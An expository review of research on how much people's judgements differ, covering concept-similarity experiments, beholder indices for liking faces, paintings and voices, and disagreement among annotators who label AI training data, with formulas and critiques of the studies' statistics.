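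Bosten and Franklin raise the more practical objection that similarity ratings can show that people respond to colours differently without showing whether the difference lies in their conscious experience. The visual system processes colour in several stages, from the light-sensitive cones in the eye to the cortex, and a difference at any stage could change which colours look similar. Models of the early signals already explain much of the pattern in the ratings. The objection does not matter to an AI developer who only wants to predict which colours people will call similar.

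### Different concepts behind the same word

Words allow more room for disagreement. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people online, half to compare animals and half to compare US politicians. Each person received one target, such as a finch, and chose which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more like it. The nine other animals make 36 pairs, and everyone judged each pair twice in the same session. People gave the same answer both times for 88% of pairs, though some may have remembered their first answer.

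The paper reports that people agree 50% of the time on average, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts. It takes this to mean that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. With only two options, people choosing by coin toss would also agree 50% of the time.

The figure can't be a simple rate of agreement. If a fraction *q* of people choose one of two options, two people picked at random agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², the formula used above for the Salinger answers. The minimum, when people are evenly split, is 50%, or a fraction of a percentage point less in a sample of about 90 people, so no concept could average 33%. The paper gives no formula, but the number may be a correlation or a score corrected for chance.

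If the 50% is a corrected score, where 0% means chance and 100% means perfect agreement, it would correspond to two people giving the same answer 75% of the time. The 88% for repeated answers is an uncorrected rate, so the fair comparison would be with 75%, not 50%. People would still agree with themselves more than with others, but the gap would be much smaller, and agreement between people would be well above chance.

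### Counting the concepts

Marti and colleagues then estimated how many different versions of each concept people had. They treated a person's 36 answers as a list and sorted people with similar lists into clusters, using a statistical model that also chooses the number of clusters. With the settings in the paper, it gives a particular grouping a probability proportional to

$$\prod_{c}(x_c-1)!\;\times\;\prod_{c}\prod_{j=1}^{36}\frac{B(a_{cj}+\alpha,\;b_{cj}+\alpha)}{B(\alpha,\alpha)}$$

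Here *x_c* is the number of people in cluster *c*, *a_cj* and *b_cj* are the numbers of its members who gave each answer to question *j*, and *B* is the beta function. The left-hand part favours a few large clusters over many small ones. The right-hand part favours clusters whose members give the same answers. The researchers set α to 0.16, which makes two answers from the same cluster agree 88% of the time, the rate at which people agreed with themselves.

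The model can assign two people different concepts even when they agree on most comparisons. With only Ana and Ben, the formula favours a single cluster if they agree on at least 26 of the 36 questions. If they agree on 25, or 69%, it favours giving them different concepts of a finch. The threshold changes as more people join.

In samples of up to 100 people, the model found between 5 and 13 clusters for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. Two randomly chosen people fell into the same cluster 14% to 70% of the time for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

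To estimate how many concepts the sample had missed, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. Its basic form is

$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

where *S* is the number of clusters found among *n* people, *f*₁ is the number of clusters with one member, and *f*₂ is the number with two. If 90 people form 10 clusters, four with one member and two with two, the estimate is about 14. A refined version of this formula gave between 5 and 50 concepts per word, which the paper summarises as at least ten to thirty variants even for common nouns.

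I would not give the exact number much weight.

The model assumes that everyone makes errors at the same rate, so someone who clicked at random would look like the only known holder of a rare concept. Such participants would raise the estimate, which depends on the square of the number of one-person clusters, and the researchers excluded nobody. They argue that their count is more likely to be too low, because 36 questions about ten animals leave many differences undetected. Both errors could be present, and nobody knows which is larger.

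The clusters may also divide up something continuous. A clustering method could sort people's heights into a dozen groups, but that wouldn't show that there are a dozen kinds of height.

A further experiment used a different task and found similar numbers of clusters. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a seal is graceful, and gave the same answer 86% of the time when a question was repeated. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They also agreed that Donald Trump is rich but disagreed about whether he is interesting. Some of these disagreements concern value more than meaning, since two people can know the same facts about seals and differ over whether seals move beautifully. In *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, the psychologist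 Susan Gelman, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that "There's something that's shared", though what people attach to a word may vary more than psychologists had thought.

### Expecting others to agree

On every trial, Marti and colleagues also asked people to guess how many others out of 100 would give the same answer. People guessed about two thirds whether the true figure was near 0% or as high as 80%, and guessed higher only for answers that nearly everyone shared.

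How far people misjudge the share of others who agree with them depends on whether they are in the majority. If a question splits people 70 to 30, a guess of 67% is 3 points too low for the majority and 37 points too high for the minority. Averaged over everyone, it is 9 points too high. The largest errors come from people who gave answers that almost nobody else gave, and some of those answers were probably slips. A person who clicks on the whale by accident will expect others to agree with the answer they meant to give.

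People may also judge variation better when they have to communicate. In *Shades of confusion* (2021), pairs of people used colours to communicate about concepts. They did badly at first when people's associations with a concept varied widely, but improved quickly as they settled on conventions. The paper concludes that people have a well-calibrated sense of how uncertain they should be about a partner's associations. This task differs from guessing a percentage for strangers because people can adjust to a partner who responds.

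### Shared dimensions with different weights

Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, looked for a simpler explanation of why people differ. In Marti and colleagues' data, 55% of people found a seal more similar to a penguin than to a whale. Those people may have been thinking of where the animals live, while the others were thinking of biological class. If so, the same difference between people should show up for many other words.

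The researchers wrote questions that set the two kinds of similarity against each other, such as whether a cow is more like a caribou (another mammal) or a rooster (another farm animal). Most of the 48 participants relied strongly on biological class, while others relied on it much less. In a further experiment with 80 people, those who favoured class for animals also tended to favour it for objects (a correlation of 0.33), choosing a motorcycle over a platform as more similar to a train.

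This resembles the INDSCAL model described earlier, in which people share a set of dimensions but weight them differently. Ana and Ben may both know that seals are mammals and live in cold water, and differ only in which fact they consider more important when judging similarity. One set of weights per person would not explain everything, though, because with a correlation of 0.33, people's tendencies for animals account for only about 11% of the variation in their tendencies for objects. Some of the rest is noise, and some may be specific to animals or to individual words.

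The weights had a modest effect on communication. Some participants gave three one-word clues to a hidden word, and others tried to guess it. Guessers did better when their weighting was closer to the clue-giver's, though the confidence interval for this effect reached zero. The measure predicted success only when the researchers based it on objects, not on animals. Unlike people in conversation, the players could not ask each other questions, so misunderstandings probably matter less in everyday life.

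### The dispute over abstract words

Researchers disagree over whether people differ more over the meanings of abstract words, such as "relationship" and "effect", than over those of concrete words, such as "finch". A larger difference would be natural, since people can see a finch but can't point to a relationship or an effect. They learn abstract words mainly through language, and each person hears them from different people.

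Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, studied how 20 adults understood 90 words. Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90* identifies the words as Chinese nouns ranging from physical objects to logical concepts. The study used ratings to work out how each person related the words to one another, and fMRI to record the brain's response to each word. On both measures, people differed more over abstract words. *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings* derived word meanings separately from the posts of each of 500 Reddit users. It also found significant differences between people, which the concreteness of the words partly explained.

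Mazurchuk and colleagues found the reverse in three fMRI experiments, in which 44, 44 and 23 people rated how familiar they were with a total of 806 nouns. The researchers measured how closely the pattern of brain activity for each noun agreed across people. In the default mode network, agreement fell as words became more concrete, with correlations of −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38. The correlations were also negative across the whole cortex and in regions that responded reliably within each person. The effect remained after adjusting for word frequency, word length, the age at which people learn a word and the variety of contexts in which it appears.

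| Study | Material | What participants did | Result for abstract words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Bi | 90 single nouns | Rated words; fMRI responses to words | Less agreement between people |
| Botch and Finn | 374 nouns within four stories | Listened | Less consistent within a person, and less distinctive of that person |
| Mazurchuk and colleagues | 806 single nouns | Rated familiarity | More agreement between people |

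Mazurchuk and colleagues cite Botch and Finn to support the view that abstract words are more idiosyncratic. But in that study, responses to abstract words were unstable, and responses to concrete words were more personal. Responses to concrete words were more reliable within individuals in 72 of 200 patches of cortex, and responses to abstract words were not more reliable in any patch.

Both studies took their concreteness scores from the same published ratings, so their disagreement does not come from different definitions of "abstract". The *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts warns that averaging such ratings hides differences between individuals, but this limitation applies equally to both studies.

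A more likely explanation is that the studies compare different things. Botch and Finn combined 187 abstract nouns into one pattern of activity for each person and story, while Mazurchuk and colleagues measured a pattern for each noun. Two people can have similar patterns for a noun without agreeing on what distinguishes it from other nouns. If every abstract noun strongly activated the same regions in Ana and Ben, because judging its familiarity takes some thought, their patterns for "freedom" would agree closely. But Ana might still place "freedom" close to "money" and Ben close to "duty", a difference that Wang and Bi's ratings would show. Deciding whether a word is familiar also doesn't require anyone to consider what it is related to.

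Which words vary more between people may also depend on the part of the brain measured. Song, Wang and Cai (2024), in *Dependence on Linguistic and Sensory Experience Predicts Individual Differences of Word Representation*, separated words people learn mostly through language from words they learn mostly through the senses. The language-based words, which tended to be abstract, varied more between people in sensory areas, while the sense-based words varied more in language areas. One possible reading is that people's responses differ most in the areas tied to the kind of experience a word depends on less. A study that measured only one set of areas could then find either kind of word more variable, depending on which set it measured.

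Abstract words also tend to have more meanings, and *CONcreTEXT norms* suggests this is one reason people agree less when they list such words' properties. Duan and Lupyan report that when people chose among meanings of "pressure", 35% favoured physical ones, such as a force pushing on an object, and 65% favoured social ones, such as manipulating what someone does. According to *When abstract becomes concrete, naturalistic encoding of concepts in the brain*, most studies of concrete and abstract words present them in isolation, which leaves each participant to pick a meaning. If Ana thinks of tyres and Ben of his boss, they will respond differently to "pressure" even if they would understand it the same way in any sentence.

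## Repeated ratings of beauty, faces and voices

Ana and Ben may agree on which paintings look alike and still want different ones on their walls. Liking is a matter of value, and psychologists measure how much of it people share by having everyone rate every item, then rate them all again. The second round shows which disagreements last.

### Two versions of the beholder index

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, applied this design to the attractiveness of faces. He counted as shared taste whatever makes two judges agree on average, and as private taste whatever makes one judge disagree with the rest in a way that repeats. Shared taste corresponds to the stimulus variance, $\sigma_s^2$, and private taste to the variance of the person-by-stimulus interaction, $\sigma_{sp}^2$. His beholder index is the private part as a share of the two combined:

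$$b_1 = \frac{\sigma_{sp}^2}{\sigma_{sp}^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

An index of 0 would mean that the judges' tastes are identical, and an index of 1 that they have nothing in common. Noise does not enter the formula. A second version also counts the variance between people's average ratings, $\sigma_p^2$, as private taste:

$$b_2 = \frac{\sigma_{sp}^2+\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_{sp}^2+\sigma_p^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

The choice between the two versions depends on whether a low average reflects taste or just a habit of giving low numbers. Hönekopp imagines a judge, Jessica, who rates three faces two points lower than everyone else does. The second version applies if she really finds them less attractive, in which case she may stay at home when another woman would go on a date. The first applies if she just prefers low numbers. The first is also enough for predicting which of several items a person will choose, because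 a low average doesn't change the order in which they rank the items.

The correlation between raters cannot replace the index, because it means little without the noise ceiling. If judges correlate at only 0.40 with one another and also at 0.40 with their own earlier ratings, they share all of their stable taste.

### Abstract paintings and men's faces

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, and to do it again a week later. A random half of the women gave their own taste, with these results:

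| Source of variance | Paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus (shared taste) | 0.460 | 1.179 |
| Person by stimulus (private taste) | 1.342 | 0.677 |
| Person (average rating) | 0.380 | 0.260 |
| Noise | 0.653 | 0.480 |
| First beholder index | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Second beholder index | 0.79 | 0.44 |

For paintings, the first index is 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460), or 0.74. About three quarters of the women's stable taste in abstract art was therefore private, compared with just over a third of their taste in faces. (The table leaves out small effects of the session, none of which exceeded 1.2% of the total.)

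The other half of the women had to ignore their own taste and rate how much people in general would like each item. Their first index was still 0.68 for paintings and 0.27 for faces, so they disagreed persistently about what other people like. Their average guesses correlated with the first group's actual liking at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for paintings. Asking raters to predict the general opinion would therefore not remove personal taste from ratings of abstract art.

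### What a perfect model of the average would miss

These figures put a ceiling on any model that predicts only the group's average. Suppose that a model knows exactly how much people in general like each painting. Its prediction for painting *j* is $s_j$, while Ana's stable taste for it is $s_j + (sp)_j$, plus a constant that doesn't affect correlations. The two parts of her taste are uncorrelated by definition, so the correlation between the prediction and her taste is

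$$r = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sp}^2}} = \sqrt{1-b_1}$$

This gives 0.51 for paintings and 0.80 for faces. The model would explain about 26% of the variance in a typical woman's stable taste in paintings, and about 64% in her taste in faces. More data from other people could not improve these figures, because the model already predicts the average perfectly.

Against a single new rating, which also contains noise, the ceilings are 0.43 for paintings and 0.71 for faces. A perfect model of the individual woman would reach 0.86 for paintings and 0.89 for faces. The two kinds of model have fairly close ceilings for faces, but the personal model's ceiling is twice as high for paintings.

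AI developers often collect choices between two items instead of ratings. If tastes are roughly normally distributed, a model of the average picks the item that a person prefers with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The ceiling is about 67% for two randomly chosen paintings and about 79% for two faces, where random guessing would score 50%. These ceilings are for a typical person. The model would score higher for someone with conventional taste and lower for someone with unusual taste.

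### Why a reliable average hides disagreement

Before Hönekopp's paper, many researchers had concluded that people largely agree about beauty. Their evidence was usually Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that estimates how well one group's average ratings would correlate with those of another group of the same size. When *k* raters correlate with one another at $\bar r$ on average, alpha is approximately

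$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

The average rating of a large enough group is reliable even if its members agree only slightly. In the study by Leder and colleagues, alpha was 0.92 for the paintings, although any two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2. Each group had about 48 women, and 48 raters whose ratings correlate at 0.19 produce an alpha of 0.92. Hönekopp gives the example of 80 judges whose ratings correlate at 0.10 and produce an alpha of 0.90.

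The mistake affects what researchers conclude about individuals. Symmetrical faces can get higher average ratings even if most judges don't prefer them, so Hönekopp recommends that researchers report how many judges prefer them.

Ratings of voices show the same gap between the average and the individual. For *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) recorded 22 Brazilian classical singers performing the same material as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and speaking the words as if to adults and to a baby. In Frankfurt, 62 listeners rated how much they liked each of the 330 recordings, in two sessions at most two weeks apart. Alpha was between 0.90 and 0.95, yet 59% to 75% of the listeners' stable taste was private.

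### From judging age to judging art

The table below compares these results with those of *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*. The paper's figures for age, masculinity, trustworthiness, dominance and parental resemblance are for photographs of strangers. The range for attractiveness combines that paper's result (31%) with those of Leder and colleagues (36%) and Hönekopp's first experiment (49%). The last column is the square root of the shared part.

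| What people rated | Private share of stable variance | Ceiling for a model of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a face | 18% | 0.91 |
| How masculine or feminine a face looks | 21% | 0.89 |
| Attractiveness of a face | 31% to 49% | 0.83 to 0.71 |
| Trustworthiness of a face | 41% | 0.77 |
| Dominance of a face | 55% | 0.67 |
| Liking for speech to a baby | 59% | 0.64 |
| Liking for lullabies and opera | 61% | 0.62 |
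| Liking for pop singing | 74% | 0.51 |
| Liking for abstract paintings | 74% | 0.51 |
| Liking for speech to adults | 75% | 0.50 |
| Resemblance to the rater's own parent | 82% | 0.42 |

People largely agree about visible facts such as age, but much less about which art and voices they like. In *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024) also found that shared variance was larger than private variance for simple judgements of faces, such as masculinity, and smaller for complex ones, such as trustworthiness.

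The private share for trustworthiness in the table is under half, at 41%. Only ten students rated each trait in that study, though, and when they judged celebrities they knew, the share rose to 55% for trustworthiness and fell from 55% to 44% for dominance. Differences of this size between traits are probably not reliable with so few raters. *Individualized models of social judgments and context-dependent representations* (2025) is consistent with the 55% estimate for trustworthiness, stating that most of the meaningful variance in complex judgements such as trustworthiness is specific to the individual.

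Judgments of parental resemblance show that a private response need not reflect taste. Each student compared the faces with a different mother or father, so the students could disagree and all be right. The index cannot separate this kind of disagreement from a difference in liking, just as repeated measurement in the Salinger experiment could not separate the effect of temperament from that of a briefing.

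Bruder and colleagues found that listeners agreed most about voices speaking to a baby, apparently because they shared a dislike of baby talk, which one listener called annoying. Agreement was equal for lullabies and opera, although the researchers had expected the most agreement about lullabies, which exist in many cultures, and the least about opera, which is a specialised technique. Agreement about opera may have been higher than expected because half of the listeners liked it and had similar ideas of how it should sound.

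### How much one person's rating varies

A disagreement between two people matters less if each would give a different answer a few minutes later. In *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023) had 50 people rate the beauty of 75 varied photographs twice in one session, on a slider from 1 to 7. The differences between the first and second ratings had a standard deviation of 0.91. Both ratings vary, so a single rating has a standard deviation of about 0.91 / √2, or 0.64 points.

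Some of that consistency could come from remembering the first answer. To check, the researchers gave each photograph a first name, such as Rose or Fred, and later asked people to rate the photographs from the names alone. These ratings differed from the originals with a standard deviation of 2.23, after a correction for guessing. The researchers then treated the second rating of a visible photograph as the best combination of a memory and a fresh look, which implies

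$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{fresh}}^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{repeat}}^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{memory}}^2}$$

With the numbers above, the standard deviation for a fresh look is 1.00 instead of 0.91, so memory made people seem only slightly more consistent than they were. Memory had a much larger effect when people rated one photograph at a time and then repeated the rating, and the standard deviation of the differences was only 0.24.

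Ratings were less stable when the photographs resembled one another. For 75 pictures of sunsets, the standard deviation of the differences between repeated ratings rose to 1.31, and each extra point given to one sunset raised the rating of the next by about 0.12. When someone rates many similar items in a row, each rating is partly a response to the previous item.

Ratings may vary more when they are repeated a week apart than within a single session. The noise in the study by Leder and colleagues corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.81 points for paintings and 0.69 for faces, compared with 0.64 for photographs within a session. However, the items also differed, which could explain some of the gap.

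How a study treats noise can also change its estimate of personal taste. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (Brielmann and Pelli, 2019) uses beauty ratings of 900 varied photographs from 757 people, and ratings of 45 photographs from another 59 people who rated each one twice. The paper attributes 58% of the variance to personal taste, about three times the 19% it attributes to shared taste, and the other 23% to variation that did not repeat.

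Those percentages come from squared correlations. Squaring is right when one variable is a prediction, but here both are noisy ratings, and the correlation between two people's ratings is already the proportion of variance they share. The unsquared correlations are about 0.44 between people and 0.88 within a person. Shared and personal taste would then each account for about half of the repeatable variance, and the beholder index would be near 0.5 instead of 0.75. That would place the photographs between faces and abstract paintings.

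### Where private taste comes from

Studying twins can help separate inherited taste from acquired taste. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* reanalysed ratings from two groups of Australian twins, one of 1,547 people and the other of 1,231. In the first group, which rated abstract images, scenes and faces, the average correlation was 0.64 between identical twins, 0.60 between fraternal twins, and 0.54 between unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. Having the same genes and growing up together therefore made people's preferences only a little more alike.

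An earlier analysis of that group's face ratings similarly traced differences in taste mostly to experiences unique to each person, according to Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder*. If so, knowing someone's family would help little in predicting which faces they find attractive.

Genes had a larger effect on how typical a person's taste was, meaning how closely their ratings followed the average of everyone else's. They accounted for about a third of the variation in typicality for scenes and faces. For abstract images they accounted for none of it, while the environment that twins share accounted for 29%. But typicality is a poor guide to what a person likes, because Ana and Ben could both have unusual taste in faces and still disagree about every face.

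### What can move the index

The beholder index depends on which items people rate, so it can change even when nobody's taste does. If the faces in the study by Leder and colleagues were replaced with a set whose average ratings were half as spread out, the stimulus variance would fall to a quarter, from 1.179 to 0.295. If the variance from private taste stayed at 0.677, the index would rise from 0.36 to 0.70. The index would also rise if an AI developer asked people to choose only between answers of nearly equal quality.

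Leder and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing paintings and faces that had received a wide range of ratings in earlier tests. Hönekopp, however, expected faces that varied in ways unrelated to their average attractiveness to bring out more private taste, while Albohn and colleagues found that more diverse faces increased the shared part. The effect of variety presumably depends on whether people value the varying features alike.

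Whether people agree more about faces or scenes can even vary between studies. In Bruder and colleagues' recalculation of data from Edward Vessel's group, one viewer's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at 0.85 for faces and 0.60 for landscapes. The Australian twins, however, agreed more about scenes than about faces.

People also use the rating scale differently, which is another complication. However, the twin study suggests that at least part of a person's average rating reflects taste. Genes accounted for 26% to 41% of the variation in these averages. In the second group, they still accounted for 27% for scenes and 29% for faces after the researchers adjusted for how high the same people's ratings were on a task unrelated to beauty. Some people therefore seem to find more beauty in things generally, which the first index does not measure.

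The first index can also count a difference in how widely people spread their ratings as a difference in taste. If Ana rates three faces 2, 4 and 6 and Ben rates them 3, 4 and 5, they agree on the order and have the same average, yet the model records an interaction because Ana's ratings are more spread out. Rating every face higher or lower by the same amount would not have this effect. Correlations are unaffected by either habit, so they allow a rough check. When students rated how masculine or feminine strangers looked, their ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another's and at 0.87 with their own repeated ratings, which suggests that about 91% of their stable judgement was shared. The index gives 79%. For dominance, the estimates are 60% from the correlations and 45% from the index. Differences in spread may explain part of both gaps, in which case some of the "private taste" in the table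 comes from some people using more extreme numbers than others.

The samples were also narrow. The own-taste figures for paintings and faces come from about half of a group of 95 young women, mostly psychology students who knew little about art, and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. Raters with more varied backgrounds might well disagree more. None of these studies asked people to judge right and wrong, so the figures may not apply to moral questions.

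Many people can also share the same "private" taste. If half of the listeners love a wide operatic vibrato and the other half hate it, their disagreement counts entirely as private taste, even though there are only two tastes. The voice study contains a hint of such groups. Listeners with more musical experience agreed more closely with the average about singing, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.40, but not about speech. Where tastes fall into a few groups, a model could raise its ceiling by learning which group a person belongs to, without learning each person's taste from scratch.

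## Disagreement among the people who label AI training data

The psychologists who measured taste in paintings had each participant rate every painting twice. AI developers usually have several annotators label each item once and then merge the labels, so nobody can tell whether a label reflected an annotator's lasting view or a mistake.

### Merging labels and measuring agreement

Suppose a developer wants a filter for hateful posts. Three to five annotators read each post and pick a label from a short list. The developer then keeps the label with the most votes or, if the labels are ratings, averages them. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, describe majority voting as the most common practice. Developers need another rule for ties. In AfriHate, a set of hate-speech datasets in African languages, some posts had four annotators, and the developers gave priority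 to "hate" when the vote split two against two.

The share of items on which annotators agree can be misleading, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed rate of agreement and *p_e* is the rate expected if each annotator kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In this invented example, Ana and Ben label 100 posts from each of two websites:

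| | Both say hateful | Both say not hateful | Only Ana says hateful | Only Ben says hateful | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate is rare | 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Hate is common | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.80 |

On the first website, each of them calls 10% of posts hateful. By chance, they would both say "hateful" 1% of the time and both say "not hateful" 81% of the time, so *p_e* is 0.82 and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. They agree just as often on the second website, but less of that agreement would be expected by chance.

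Real datasets show the same effect, which James (2026) discusses in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures. In the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of social media posts, all the annotators agreed on 75% of posts, yet kappa was only 0.28. Only about 9% of the posts were labeled "hate", so most of the agreement was on obviously harmless posts.

Belay and colleagues list kappas for 40 datasets in 18 languages. The values range from 0.20 for emotions in Swahili to 0.79 for hate speech in Kinyarwanda. GoEmotions, an English emotion dataset with 82 annotators, has a kappa of 0.29, and HateXplain, an English hate-speech dataset, has one of 0.46. For larger groups of annotators, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale and allows for missing labels. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports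 alphas of 0.44 for politeness, 0.27 for toxic comments and 0.24 for the safety of chatbot conversations.

As with a single round of joke ratings, a low score does not show whether people disagreed out of carelessness or conviction.

### Telling the causes apart

Some disagreement comes from the instructions. Khurana and colleagues give the example of "Berlin decided", where one annotator may mark Berlin as a place and another as an organisation, because nobody told them what to do when a city stands for a government. In other cases, the item lacks information. Whether a post that contains a reclaimed slur is hateful depends on who wrote it. Each cause calls for different evidence:

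| Cause | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Inattention | Very short answering times, failures on questions with obvious answers, and labels that the annotator corrects on review |
| Unclear instructions | Agreement rises when similar annotators label the same items under clearer instructions |
| Ambiguous item | Annotators explain that they read the item differently, and agree once they have the missing context |
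| Passing state | The annotator's labels match within a session but change on another day |
| Stable personal view | The annotator gives the same label weeks later, differs from others, and keeps to it after getting clearer instructions and more context |

Annotators' explanations can reveal differences that don't show in their labels. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked people to explain their answers in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In about 13% of the resulting dataset, people gave the same label but understood the text differently. Labels also varied, even on 12 items that annotators had labeled unanimously in an earlier dataset.

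The pattern of answers can also help distinguish real disagreement from carelessness. In keynote slides, Plank (2022) cites Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski's analysis of the same kind of task. For 20% of sentence pairs, the judgements formed a substantial second cluster instead of scattering around one answer. Careless clicking would be unlikely to produce a second cluster, but only asking the same people again could show whether each person stays in the same one.

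### Labelling the same item twice

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics publications and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves when they labelled the same items again. More than half of those were about machine translation. Over a quarter didn't make clear how long annotators waited before relabelling, and most of the others repeated items within the same session, when people may remember their first answer.

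The researchers then ran their own test. They chose 50 items from each of four datasets, all with high disagreement among the original annotators. Sixteen people labelled them, then labelled them again two weeks later. The tasks were to decide whether a post is offensive, whether a text is positive or negative, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether an expression refers to something (anaphora). The table turns their agreement rates into rates of disagreement:

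| Task | Two people disagree | One person changes their label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1 points |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6 points |
| Entailment | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 points |
| Anaphora | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3 points |
| Overall | 33.3% | 25.8% | 7.5 points |

If people had no lasting differences, Ana's second label would match her first no more often than it matched Ben's. The last column therefore roughly measures how much lasting differences add to disagreement. Overall, they add 7.5 of the 33.3 points, a little under a quarter. The other 25.8 points are no larger than the disagreement between one person's own labels made two weeks apart.

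Entailment has the largest difference, although researchers usually consider judging it more objective than judging offence. The study had only 16 people and 50 items per task, so that ranking could easily change in a larger one. The items were also unusually contentious, so the share may not hold for ordinary data. Even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5% of their labels, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%, so the instability was not due to a few bad annotators.

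Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped that repeated labels would also separate subjective items from ambiguous ones. People should disagree with one another on both kinds, but each person should repeat their own label more consistently when the item is subjective. Two researchers read the items and sorted them into categories, but their agreement was poor, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47. The categories they settled on were not significantly related to how consistent the annotators had been.

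How consistently a person labels the same material depends heavily on the task. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports that one expert in medieval Latin gave the same grammatical analysis at least 99% of the time when a phrase recurred weeks or months later. The study calls this an upper bound because repeated formulas are the easiest case. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) reports an alpha of about 0.80 for one person who sorted the same news articles by topic twice. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 0.93 on the same test, though consistent labels can still be wrong.

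An annotator can be consistent in one part of a judgement but not in another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story. When the expert repeated the task months later, they divided the text in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. When annotators rated the same pair again, their ratings never changed by more than one point, but different annotators agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning (alpha = 0.33). Their disagreements therefore seem to reflect lasting personal judgement, although one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale.

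Annotators can also change in the same direction. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own first scores (0.58 and 0.42). They may have come to understand the task in the same way. If so, their first disagreements were largely about the task, and a model of each annotator built from the first scores would have captured a difference that soon disappeared.

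### Chatbot conversations with a hundred raters

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement between annotators contains information and should not be treated only as error. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues applied the idea to chatbot safety in *DICES Dataset* (2023). DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety, and the dataset's conversations come from people trying to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful.

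In the more balanced of the dataset's two parts, 123 Americans from four racial and ethnic groups and three age groups each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers later removed 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, enough to see how opinion divides. The other part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States.

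Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy for each of the 350 conversations. A single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe", so a rater who wrongly clicks "yes" on 1% of questions will rate about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Some of the disagreement in the overall ratings may come from such slips.

Company safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. The experts write the rating guidelines, so they may have spotted violations that ordinary raters missed. Or the raters may have understood the rules and thought the conversations harmless. Each person rated each conversation only once, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed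 to separate sincere beliefs from noise.

Later datasets have extended the approach to more countries and other media. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) compare DICES with several of them. In PRISM, about 1,300 people rated their own conversations with chatbots. In D3CODE, 4,300 people rated offensive comments, and in DIVE, 636 people rated AI-generated images. Out of 1,062 candidate papers, Saakyan and colleagues found only eight datasets that recorded both where raters came from and basic facts such as age and gender.

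### Where offensive becomes hateful

Most datasets have far fewer labels per item, so a majority vote can hide a close decision. In HateXplain, three crowdworkers labelled each of about 20,000 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the three workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Majority voting discards one of the three labels when the vote is two to one, so it removes at least 16% of the labels in the training data.

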